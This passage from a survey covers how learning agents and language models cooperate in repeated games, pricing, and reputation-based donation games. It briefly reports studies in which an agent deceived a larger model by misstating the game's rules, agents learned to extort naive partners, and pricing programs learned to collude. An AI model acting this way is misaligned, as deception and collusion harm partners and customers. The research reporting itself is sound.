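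Hutter also tested SOS, a variant of LOLA that limits the shaping term. The SOS responder never became less willing to accept low offers. In another game, two SOS agents earned more than two LOLA agents, but each agent earned more by using LOLA, whichever method its partner used. Choosing a learning method was therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma for the agents' owners, so LOLA's good results in the table above do not carry over to every game.

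### Proximal LOLA

What LOLA learns also depends on how a program represents its strategy. One program might store the probabilities of cooperating directly, while another stores the weights of a neural network that produces them. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) applied one LOLA step to two neural networks that behaved identically but had different weights, and the resulting strategies were very different. When they rewrote the stored probabilities as combinations of other numbers, LOLA never found tit-for-tat.

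The cause is that LOLA takes steps of a certain size in the stored numbers, and the same step can change one program's behaviour slightly and another's drastically. Proximal LOLA, or POLA, limits the change in behaviour instead. At each update, the agent looks for the strategy that maximises

own payoff after the partner's update − penalty for changing its own behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues' method penalizes an update according to how much it changes the probability of each action in each situation, and it assumes that the partner updates in the same way. The penalty doesn't depend on how the program stores these probabilities. Computing the exact update is usually impractical, so they used approximations that are only roughly independent of the representation.

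In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, POLA agents with neural networks learned tit-for-tat even when cooperation brought small gains, but LOLA agents did not. When strategies could depend on the entire history of the game, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a partner that always defected. LOLA agents often learned to always defect. POLA also did better than LOLA in a small version of Coins. It worked nearly as well when agents had to infer each other's strategies, which makes it more realistic for agents with different owners. However, agents usually have to simulate many games for each update.

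### How extortion turns into cooperation

It was still unclear why two agents that each try to steer the other for their own benefit end up cooperating. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on extortion, in which a player makes cooperation its partner's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains.

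The agents were trained on long series of games. A naive partner changes its strategy after each game in the series, while the "learning-aware" agent remembers the whole series and updates its strategy only at the end. The learning-aware agent can therefore discover how its behaviour affects the partner's learning without knowing the partner's learning rule or the internal details of the partner's strategy.

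In the first step of the explanation, learning-aware agents learn to extort naive ones, even if they start by always defecting. A naive partner gives in because it adjusts to whatever earns it more reward.

In the second step, two extorters meet. They would do badly against each other if their strategies were fixed, but both are still learning, and each rewards the other for cooperating more. Their extortion strategies therefore turn into cooperative ones.

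The third step explains how this can start from mutual defection. Groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection because no agent changed strategy during a series, so none saw that rewarding cooperation would make a partner more cooperative. In mixed groups, the learning-aware agents learned to extort by playing naive agents and to cooperate by playing one another. Their cooperation therefore depended on having naive agents to exploit.

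This also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts with its partner's current strategy. If it simulates only a few learning steps, the simulated learner still resembles the real partner, which is itself an extorter, and the two agents learn to cooperate. If it simulates many steps, the resemblance disappears and the agent learns only to extort. Meulemans and colleagues trained LOLA agents with 20 simulated steps, and the agents did badly against each other but extorted a new naive learner. Adding a term for each agent's immediate payoff against its current partner improved their results.

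The theory was easier to demonstrate with exact payoffs than with agents that learn from experience. A naive partner usually learns from a batch of games at once, so each move only slightly affects its next strategy, but that strategy then affects every game in the next batch. Meulemans and colleagues designed a learning rule that adds up these small effects. Agents with this rule extorted naive partners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of partner they faced. With two other rules that gave the current game too much weight, the whole group defected.

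The results were similar in a two-player version of Cleanup, in which agents can freeze each other for a while. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more equally and froze each other less often than agents trained by the other rules. They led naive partners to do more than half of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other rules.

### Learning the partner during the game

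Meulemans and colleagues still had to divide the agents into fast and slow learners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that one agent can be both. Their agents are small neural networks that read the history of the current game before each move and can use it to adapt to their partner during the game (in-context learning). Training then changes the network between games. An agent can therefore be extorted within a game, like a naive learner, while learning over many games to extort others.

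The agents played Prisoner's Dilemma games of 100 rounds, half against another learning agent and half against fixed memory-one strategies with random probabilities of cooperating. They had to work out from their partner's moves which kind they were facing. Weis and colleagues tried a standard reinforcement-learning method and a new one in which the agent predicts the rest of the game and favours moves with good predicted results. Both methods led to cooperation between learning agents.

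Two changes to the training made cooperation collapse into mutual defection:

- **No fixed strategies.** When learning agents trained only against each other, they had no need to learn how to adapt to different partners.
- **Known partners.** When agents received a description of each fixed strategy and a label for other learning agents, they no longer had to work out who they were facing.

The second result is surprising because information about a partner's past behaviour helps sustain fair offers and trust. In this case, the label identified the kind of partner an agent had, so the agent could use one strategy for fixed partners and defect against learning ones. Without the label, it had to keep responding to its partner's behaviour, which made it open to influence.

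Weis and colleagues then tested the explanation in stages. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to find a good reply to each of them within a single game. When they froze this agent's network and trained a second agent against it, the second agent learned to extort the first. Finally, they took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, within games and from one game to the next.

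This last stage was reliable only with the predictive method. With the standard method, pairs of extorters first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The standard method had also produced a harsher exploiter in the previous stage. That exploiter earned about 1.25 points a round, compared with about 0.9 for the one trained with the predictive method and 1 for mutual cooperation.

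The fixed length of 100 rounds could also become a problem, because cooperation can unravel backward from a known last round. Weis and colleagues say that their networks are small enough for 100 rounds to approximate an endless game. A larger network might learn to count the rounds and defect near the end.

Weis and colleagues tested only two-player games with one set of payoffs and an equal split between learning and fixed partners. In a larger group, an agent that responds to one member's defection by defecting also punishes the cooperators, so influencing one partner at a time would be harder. Richer games may have several cooperative outcomes that favour different players, as chicken does, and the experiments do not show whether mutual extortion would lead agents to agree on one of them.

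### Training language models to reciprocate

Weis and colleagues hope that their method will suit large language models, which already adapt to what they read and have learned from many kinds of behaviour. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that ordinary reinforcement learning makes such models greedy. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by having each play against itself. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the moves were labelled only A and B, all the models started fairly cooperative and drifted towards defection. This doesn't contradict the idea that training with varied partners helps, because each model played only against itself.

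The remedy that Piche and colleagues chose was Advantage Alignment. LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of values in the network, which makes it impractical for language models. Advantage Alignment changes only the signal that tells the agent whether to repeat a move:

signal = own advantage now + β × partner's advantage now × own recent advantages.

An "advantage" measures how much better than expected a move turned out for a player. The second term encourages moves that help the partner if the agent has recently done well, and discourages them if it has recently done badly. The effect is similar to tit-for-tat, but it also works in games with no single "cooperate" move. With β set to zero, every run ended in greedy play.

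One of the games, Trust-and-Split, requires conversation. Two players divide 10 coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each claims a number of coins. If their claims total more than 10, they receive coins in proportion to their claims. They do best over many rounds by being honest about their hands and letting the player with the winning hand take all the coins, which earns each player an average of 50 points a round. If both always claim all the coins, they average 27.5.

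Models with ordinary training were honest about their hands but claimed all the coins anyway. The table shows average points per round for Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. The "cooperators" learned to maximise the two players' combined reward.

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
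| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The models trained with Advantage Alignment got most of the gains from cooperation and lost little to greedy partners. They also took more than an equal share when playing with cooperators, just as LOLA agents do with naive learners.

Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to exploit fixed partners. One learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model given little time to reason, partly by misstating the rules. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the larger model accepted this. Another agent, trained the same way against the Advantage Alignment models, found no way to exploit them and learned to cooperate.

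The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with Olmo, a model from another family, ended in garbled output. In one of the other games, training also failed unless the agent sometimes played against older versions of itself. The agents needed each other's rewards during training, though not afterwards. This is easy for one developer to arrange but difficult for competing companies. All the games had two players.

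### Programs that set prices

Sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma because they earn more if they all charge high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the others. When sellers cooperate, their customers pay higher prices.

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of simulations, by Calvano and colleagues in 2020 and by Klein in 2021, in which competing Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices. The programs often learned to keep prices high. If one cut its price, average prices fell and then gradually rose again. The programs had learned to punish undercutting and then forgive it, which is how reciprocity sustains cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

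These programs were naive learners, so buyers get only limited protection from such learners' tendency to defect. To see when such learners cooperate, Kasberger and colleagues used a simpler game in which cooperating corresponds to setting a high price and defecting to setting a low one. Two cooperators earn R each, and two defectors earn 25 each. A lone defector earns 50 and its partner earns 12. They compared pairs of Q-learners with pairs of people for three values of R and four continuation probabilities.

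With the standard settings, people cooperated more than the programs in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The programs never cooperated when R and the continuation probability were both low. Programs that experimented more did better, and they cooperated more than people when both values were very high. A seller's choice of settings can therefore affect whether its pricing program colludes.

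The programs also cooperated differently from people. Both used tit-for-tat, but programs that always trained with the same partner often used win-stay, lose-shift, which people rarely use. Some learned to cooperate only after both players had defected. Two programs with this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which in a market would make prices keep jumping up and down. When programs trained with changing partners in larger groups, this rule disappeared, and many learned to stop cooperating after any defection, a strategy common among people.

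A regulator who searches only for the strategies that people use might therefore miss collusion. In a 2022 experiment by Werner, which Kasberger and colleagues also describe, pricing programs sometimes colluded more than people did. None of the programs in these studies used LOLA or Advantage Alignment. Such methods could make collusion more reliable, because they teach agents to reciprocate for the players' benefit without taking anyone else into account.

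## Reputation and cooperation between strangers

Tit-for-tat, learned trust and co-player shaping all need the same partners to meet repeatedly, because a player can reward or punish only someone it meets again. Among strangers, rewards have to come from third parties. In indirect reciprocity, someone who helps a stranger today may receive help tomorrow from another person who has heard about it. A reputation for refusing low offers had a similar effect in the Ultimatum Game.

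### The donation game

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. In each round, two members of a population meet at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can give the recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself, or do nothing. Two donation games, one in each direction, make up a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player receives b − c if both cooperate and nothing if both defect.

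Suppose that everyone helps unless they know that the recipient is a defector, and that a donor knows the recipient's record with probability q. Over two games, one in each role, a cooperative player earns b − c. A lone defector pays nothing but receives b only from donors who don't know its record, so it earns (1 − q)b on average. With these payoffs, which appear in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, helping is better when

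b − c > (1 − q)b, which means q > c/b.

If a donor gives up 1 point to give the recipient 5, donors must know the recipient's record more than one time in five. If the recipient gains only 1.25 points, they must know it more than four times in five. De Silva and Sigmund's threshold of one half for the Trust Game is also the ratio of cost to benefit, 15 dollars to 30.

### The flaw in image scoring

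Image scoring is the simplest way to turn a player's record into a reputation. Their score rises with each donation and falls with each refusal, and donors help recipients whose score is high enough.

Under image scoring, a donor who refuses to help a known defector loses as much reputation as one who refuses out of greed, because the score doesn't depend on who the recipient was. Refusing saves the donor c. If the next donor knows about the refusal with probability q, and then withholds a donation worth b, the expected loss is qb. Cooperation requires qb to be greater than c, but under that condition a self-interested donor also does better by helping the defector. Players therefore become less willing to punish anyone as the reputation system gets stronger.

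Image scoring is also vulnerable to the kind of drift that let selfish players take over in the Ultimatum Game. When there are no defectors, players who help everyone earn the same as those who discriminate, so unconditional helpers can become common by chance, and defectors can then spread.

### Rules that excuse a just refusal

The remedy is to consider the recipient's reputation when judging a donor's action. The table shows the reputation a donor gets under each of four rules.

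| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| **Simple standing** | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| **Stern judging** | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| **Shunning** | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under simple standing, a donor who refuses to help a bad recipient gives up no payoff and keeps a good reputation. Players who discriminate therefore do better than those who help everyone, as long as occasional mistakes leave a few players with bad reputations. Stern judging also gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a bad recipient, which puts players who help everyone at a greater disadvantage. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that this rule emerged in simulated evolution and attributed its success to combining harsh punishment with quick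 forgiveness. Under shunning, a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether or not it helps, so bad reputations spread.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all the rules that sort players into good and bad, including rules that consider the donor's own reputation. Pairing these rules with the possible ways of acting on them gives 4,096 combinations. Eight of them, now known as the "leading eight", keep cooperation high and resist invasion by any other way of acting. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) summarises what the eight have in common. Good players help each other and stay good by doing so. Anyone who refuses to help a good player becomes bad. A good player can refuse to help a bad one and stay good, and a bad player can become good again by helping a good one.

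This leaves open whether a good donor may help a bad recipient, and how to judge a bad donor who helps a bad recipient and one who refuses. Each of these three judgements has two possible answers, which gives eight rules. They include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning, because both condemn a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient.

Glynatsi and colleagues also worked out how much error these rules can stand if everyone shares the same opinion of each player. Let m be the chance that a player gets the wrong reputation, e the chance that a player who means to help fails to, and d the chance that a refusal looks like help. Simple standing and stern judging are both stable when

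b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2m)(1 − e)(1 − d)].

If all three chances are 10 per cent, the benefit must be at least 1.54 times the cost, so the rules tolerate a good deal of error. The condition is the same for stern judging and simple standing, but players who depart from stern judging lose more on average.

### When observers disagree

The rules are much more fragile when people form their own opinions. Suppose Ann thinks Carl is good, Ben thinks Carl is bad, and both watch Dora decide whether to help Carl. Under stern judging, Ann approves and Ben disapproves if Dora helps, and the reverse happens if she refuses. Either way, they now disagree about Dora too, and they will disagree about the next person who decides whether to help her. Under simple standing, they disagree about Dora only if she refuses. Under image scoring, their opinions of Carl don't affect how they judge her.

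*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated populations of 50 players in which a player who helped lost 1 point and the recipient gained 5. Players saw about 90 per cent of other players' interactions and misread 5 per cent of what they saw. Each of the leading eight strategies competed separately against players who always help and players who always defect, and players tended to imitate whoever earned more.

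Defectors took over almost completely when the competing rule was stern judging or simple standing. Players using stern judging ended up giving everyone a random reputation. Simple standing has another weakness because it gives a defector a good reputation for refusing to help another defector. In a population with equal numbers of all three types, players using simple standing regarded 31 per cent of defectors as good.

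Only one of the eight rules, consistent standing, did well, with players using it 89 per cent of the time. It differs from stern judging only when the donor and recipient both have bad reputations. In that case, the donor should help under consistent standing but refuse under stern judging. Even so, cooperation rarely exceeded 65 per cent.

One remedy is to make people's opinions of each other agree again. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that gossip may do this, and *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* models an institution that judges everyone and broadcasts the result. If everyone accepts its verdicts, an institution of the right size and strictness can support as much cooperation as stern judging does, whichever of the four rules the society uses. Another remedy is to replace "good" and "bad" with a graded score, as studied in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary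 Biology's *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation*.

### Learners in two groups

A rule that is stable in theory may still be hard for agents to learn, and they may learn to apply it only within their own group. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) tested both possibilities with 50 independent Q-learners, split into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5 that differed only in their label. Before acting, a donor saw the recipient's reputation, good or bad, and whether they were in the same group. A fixed rule then gave the donor a new public reputation.

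The rule could judge dealings within a group differently from dealings between groups. Each type of dealing had 16 possible rules, which gave 256 combinations. Smit and Santos measured how often donors helped, and calculated fairness by dividing the poorer group's average payoff by the richer group's.

They first calculated which combinations could be stable when the benefit was five times the cost. In all the combinations that scored highest on both measures, the rule within groups and the rule between groups were each either simple standing or stern judging. Image scoring destroyed cooperation when used within groups, but did little harm between groups as long as simple standing or stern judging applied within them. Using image scoring between groups could therefore be useful where little is known about outsiders' reputations.

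Under some rules that treated the groups differently, majority members ended up helping only each other and minority members helped nobody. If the majority never helped anyone, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members, though a defecting minority did not have this effect on the majority. Rules that ignored group labels produced fair outcomes but not always much cooperation, since two groups are also equally well off when nobody helps anyone.

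The learners had a harder task because donors only lost points by donating. Each agent therefore treated any help it received as a result of its own last action as a donor. This let it learn that helping earned it points, but only after a delay. Even when a donation gave the recipient ten times what the donor lost, some of the rules that should have supported fair cooperation led to less cooperation, less fairness or both. Stern judging and similar rules came close to the predicted results.

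Smit and Santos conclude that independent learners need strict rules. A likely reason is that under stern judging, helping and refusing always give the donor different reputations. Under simple standing, a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps a good reputation either way, so the agent learns only from the cost of helping. But stern judging was not always enough. With smaller benefits, the result depended heavily on how many agents initially preferred to help good recipients and refuse bad ones, whatever their group.

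These agents also never disagreed about anyone's reputation, and they did not have to develop the stern judging rule themselves. Since the rule does so badly when opinions differ, the results support using it only where a central record keeps opinions the same.

### Language models over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether language models would develop a rule for judging others without being given one. In each generation, 12 agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. A donor could give away any share of its units, and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, and the agents did not know how many rounds they would play. A donor saw what share the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what the agent who received that gift had given before that, and so on for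 up to three steps.

Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy before the game. The six agents with the most units survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Survival depended on rank, so a donor was also helping a competitor for one of the six places. Vallinder and Hughes did five runs of ten generations for each of three models from 2024, and every agent in a run used the same model.

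Only the agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer on average from generation to generation. In the best run for each model, the average share donated rose by 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. All five GPT-4o runs declined, while several Gemini runs improved before cooperation collapsed. The pattern was similar when recipients received 1.5 or 3 times the donation instead of double.

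Cooperation failed to develop in two of Claude's five runs, although Vallinder and Hughes describe its success as reliable. Donors in those two runs gave 44 and 47 per cent on average in the first generation, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the successful runs. Cooperation may therefore need a certain level of initial generosity to develop. But even if initial generosity made no difference, the three successful runs would be the three most generous initially one time in ten by chance.

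The strategies became more complicated over the generations. One first-generation Claude agent opened by giving 40 per cent and then gave the average of the donations it could see. A tenth-generation agent opened with 62 per cent, gave most weight to the recipient's own last donation, and cut its donation to anyone who had given less than 24 per cent. One first-generation GPT-4o agent opened with 20 per cent, and one in the tenth generation opened with 6 per cent.

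When donors could see only the recipient's last donation, cooperation increased less among Claude agents, and Gemini's small improvement disappeared. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a longer record may help agents distinguish justified refusals from selfish ones, or may simply help them judge how generous the population is. The tenth-generation Claude strategy fits the second explanation better, because it lowers the donation if the recipient's own partner was stingy, even though the recipient would then have had an excuse for giving little.

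In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. The results differed sharply between models:

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect on average resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 0.06% | Increased |
| **GPT-4o** | 1.65% | Changed little |
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 14.29% | Fell substantially |

Claude agents hardly ever punished anyone, so if the option to punish helped them, it must have worked mainly as a threat. Their results varied so much between runs that the improvement could also be due to chance. Gemini agents destroyed a large part of what they had by punishing, as the envious learners in Harvest did with their fines.

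It is also unclear whether selection caused the changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Donations could therefore have risen or fallen even if survival had been random. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition to its own experiment to separate this kind of bias from the effects of selection.

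### Gossip instead of an official record

Vallinder and Hughes supplied accurate records automatically. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, replaced them with gossip. Only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did. The recipient, who could lie, then sent everyone a message about it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own long-term payoff, and no pair met twice.

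Zhu and colleagues compared games of different lengths. If the agents know which round is the last, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for everyone to defect throughout, with or without gossip. In an endless game without gossip, nobody can learn about a stranger's past, so defection is again the only equilibrium. Gossip makes cooperation possible in the endless game. Players alternate between the two roles, so a donor who refuses saves c now and loses b in the next round. If a player values the next round's payoff at γ times its present value, refusing doesn't pay as long as

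γb ≥ c, which means γ ≥ c/b.

This works if recipients report truthfully and donors refuse anyone with a reported defection. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, because gossip has no effect if everyone ignores it.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models in the endless donation game with γ set to 0.99. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
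|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o Mini** | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking** | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking** | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| **o4-mini** | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| **Kimi-K2** | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

Gossip increased cooperation with every model, though the results for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen varied widely between runs. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, never cooperated without gossip. Even with gossip, they mostly defected when they knew which round was the last, while some chat models went on cooperating. When Zhu and colleagues lowered γ, cooperation generally fell, especially among the reasoning models. These models therefore seem to cooperate when it is in their interest, which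 makes their behaviour easier to predict but also dependent on how the game is described. The scores show that each agent made only four donation decisions, even in games that the instructions described as endless.

Zhu and colleagues also found that gossip raised the agents' total earnings in an investment game and in a market. The investment game was like the Trust Game, with amounts on a continuous scale and conditions that changed from round to round. In the market, sellers chose the quality of their products.

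The agents coped fairly well with defectors. They helped a silent defector less and less as reports about it accumulated. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than two defectors who praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else, partly because the honest agents checked the gossip against their own experience.

Cooperation fell sharply when recipients could send only a 1 or a 0 with no agreed meaning. Even when 1 meant "good" and 0 meant "bad", several models did worse than with full messages. Unlike a single digit, a full message can explain why a donor refused. Because everyone reads the same messages, gossip may also prevent the private disagreements that cause stern judging to fail. Reputation does not always work this well with language models, and in Tewolde and colleagues' comparison it did less for cooperation than mediators or contracts.

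### Language models as judges of people

People also ask language models for advice about other people's behaviour, so the models' judgements could affect human reputations. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short cases in which one person helps or refuses to help another, for example with money or food. Each case stated the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient, and the model had to call the donor good or bad.

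All the models except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. When the recipient was bad, most still approved of helping but varied in how they judged a refusal, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging, while Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no clear rule. Nearly all the models' judgments also varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, and even more with the kind of help involved.

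Pires and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 people who judge each other by a given rule and copy successful behaviour. Helping gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up, and everyone held the same opinion of each person. People cooperated about 96 per cent of the time under rules close to stern judging, 75 per cent near simple standing, 51 per cent near image scoring and 24 per cent near shunning. Most of the models' rules would therefore lead to cooperation between half and three quarters of the time. GPT-4o's rule led to less cooperation than expected for a rule so close to simple standing, because the model sometimes approved of refusing to help a good recipient.

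The models ranked differently when people held private opinions of each other instead of relying on shared reputations. Llama 3.3 70B's rule had produced the most cooperation of the models in the comparison, but with private opinions it produced almost none. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation with shared reputations but lost little of it when opinions were private. A model that gives good advice to a platform with a shared rating system could therefore give bad advice to people who each consult it privately.

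The figures show what would happen if everyone adopted a model's judgements and chose between always helping, never helping and helping only those judged good. No people took part, so the size of any real effect is unknown.

Pires and colleagues also tried to steer several models with extra instructions. When they told a model that its aim was to maximise cooperation, it moved towards image scoring, which is a sensible choice when opinions are private but a poor one when they are shared. Asking models to imagine themselves as the donor made one more forgiving and another harsher.

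Newer models have similar difficulty with justified refusals in groups. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang et al., 2026) studied games in which three players can each contribute to a common fund. The rules that best sustained cooperation required a player to contribute when both of the others had good reputations, but allowed a player with a good reputation to hold back if even one of them had a bad one. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back in almost every case. After reading an explanation of when defection can be justified, they more often accepted holding back when both partners had bad reputations, but only occasionally when just one did. If a population relied on these judgments, free riders could spread before anyone could refuse them without losing reputation.

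## Language models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Language models differ in how they judge other people's behaviour, and they differ at least as much in how they play games themselves. To test a model, researchers describe the payoffs in words, list the moves so far and ask for its next move. The model relies on what it has learned from text and from its developer's training rather than on a programmed rule like tit-for-tat, so researchers have to infer its strategy from its moves.

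### Twenty-five models compared

In April 2026 Affonso published the broadest comparison, covering 51,906 trials of 38 games with 25 models from seven developers. Ten of the games concern cooperation. Four of these are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the others include games in which players pay into a common fund or share a limited resource. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number. Affonso labelled the moves with neutral letters and changed the letters from trial to trial, so that models could not react to a word like "defect".

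The table shows six of the models. All figures are percentages and pool the ten cooperation games.

| Model | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
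| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Of all 25 models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall rate and GPT-5 Nano had the lowest. The models were much more alike in auctions and in games where players only need to coordinate.

The overall rates are a rough measure. In one of the ten games, players decide whether to go to a bar that may be crowded, and it is unclear what cooperating would mean. In two of the four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the temptation payoff is so high that two players who take turns exploiting each other earn at least as much as two who always cooperate.

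The models also faced different partners. The 16 models in the main design, most of them cheaper, played each other, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies. The nine most capable models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial per pairing. Many of those strategies reward cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72 per cent of rounds, compared with 50 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's. Opus itself cooperated 32 percentage points more often than Haiku, and Affonso suggests on this basis that Anthropic's more capable models are more cooperative. But if Haiku had seen the same mix of cooperation and defection as Opus, and had responded to each at the rates it actually did, the gap would have been about 17 points. This is only an estimate, because partners' moves also depend on the model's own.

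### Changes from one generation to the next

Affonso reports that cooperation fell 33-fold over successive OpenAI models and rose nearly sevenfold over successive Google models. The OpenAI comparison starts with GPT-4o Mini, which cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time, and ends with GPT-5 Nano, a model from a smaller class. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 38.5 and then 6.3 per cent, an eightfold drop. Among the full-size models, it fell from 53.7 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 23.0 for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4 for GPT-5.4.

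Google's increase is a fairer comparison because all the models belong to the Flash line, whose cooperation rate rose from 8.3 to 28.5 and then 56.8 per cent. But in the larger Pro line, cooperation fell from 56.2 per cent in Gemini 3 to 35.7 per cent in Gemini 3.1. Affonso calls the developer the best predictor of how cooperative a model is. That fits Anthropic, whose four most capable models all cooperated between 69 and 72 per cent of the time, but OpenAI's models range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent.

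A company that replaces a model with its successor may therefore get a very different player, and it cannot predict the direction of the change from how the developer's earlier models played. For the same reason, these figures are a poor guide to models released since.

### The last round

People still cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in a known last round, when nobody can punish defection, according to figures Affonso cites. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 56 to 59 per cent of the time in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 61 per cent in round nine to 32 per cent in round ten, the last round. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 54 per cent to zero between the same two rounds.

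Affonso interprets the Opus pattern as cooperation for its own sake and the Gemini pattern as exploitation of trust built over nine rounds. Each pattern has a simpler explanation. Opus 4.6 cooperated 55.6 per cent of the time in round nine and 56.9 per cent in round ten, so its behaviour barely changed as the game ended. A program that copied its partner's last move and ignored the round number would produce the same result. Opus's written explanations refer to fairness even in the last round, which is some evidence for Affonso's view, but Affonso concedes that such models may not be inclined to apply backward induction.

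Defecting only in the last round, as Gemini 3 Pro did, is the best reply to tit-for-tat, one of the strategies it faced. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating for all ten rounds earns 30 points. Defecting only in the last round earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, and defecting in the last two earns 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30. A player who maximised its own points against a known reciprocator would do the same as Gemini, so its partner could rely on its cooperation only until the game was about to end.

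### What the two reciprocity measures can show

Affonso classified the models by how often they cooperated after their partner had cooperated and after their partner had defected (the middle columns of the table). A "strict reciprocator" scores above 60 per cent on the first measure and below 10 per cent on the second. A "grudge-holder" also scores above 60 on the first but below 3 on the second. An "unconditional defector" scores below 20 on the first and below 10 on the second. Several other models also cooperated more after cooperation than after defection, but by a smaller margin. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B did the reverse, cooperating 14.3 per cent of the time after cooperation and 22.2 per cent after defection, so a partner could get slightly more cooperation from it by defecting.

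Most of Anthropic's models count as strict reciprocators and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders, but this distinction is doubtful. Tit-for-tat never cooperates straight after a defection, so these thresholds would make it a grudge-holder, although Axelrod admired it for being forgiving. A player holds a grudge when it still refuses to cooperate after its partner has gone back to cooperating, and neither measure isolates that situation. The counts are also small for the most capable models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 8 of its partners' 179 defections, and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181.

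### Trust and bargaining

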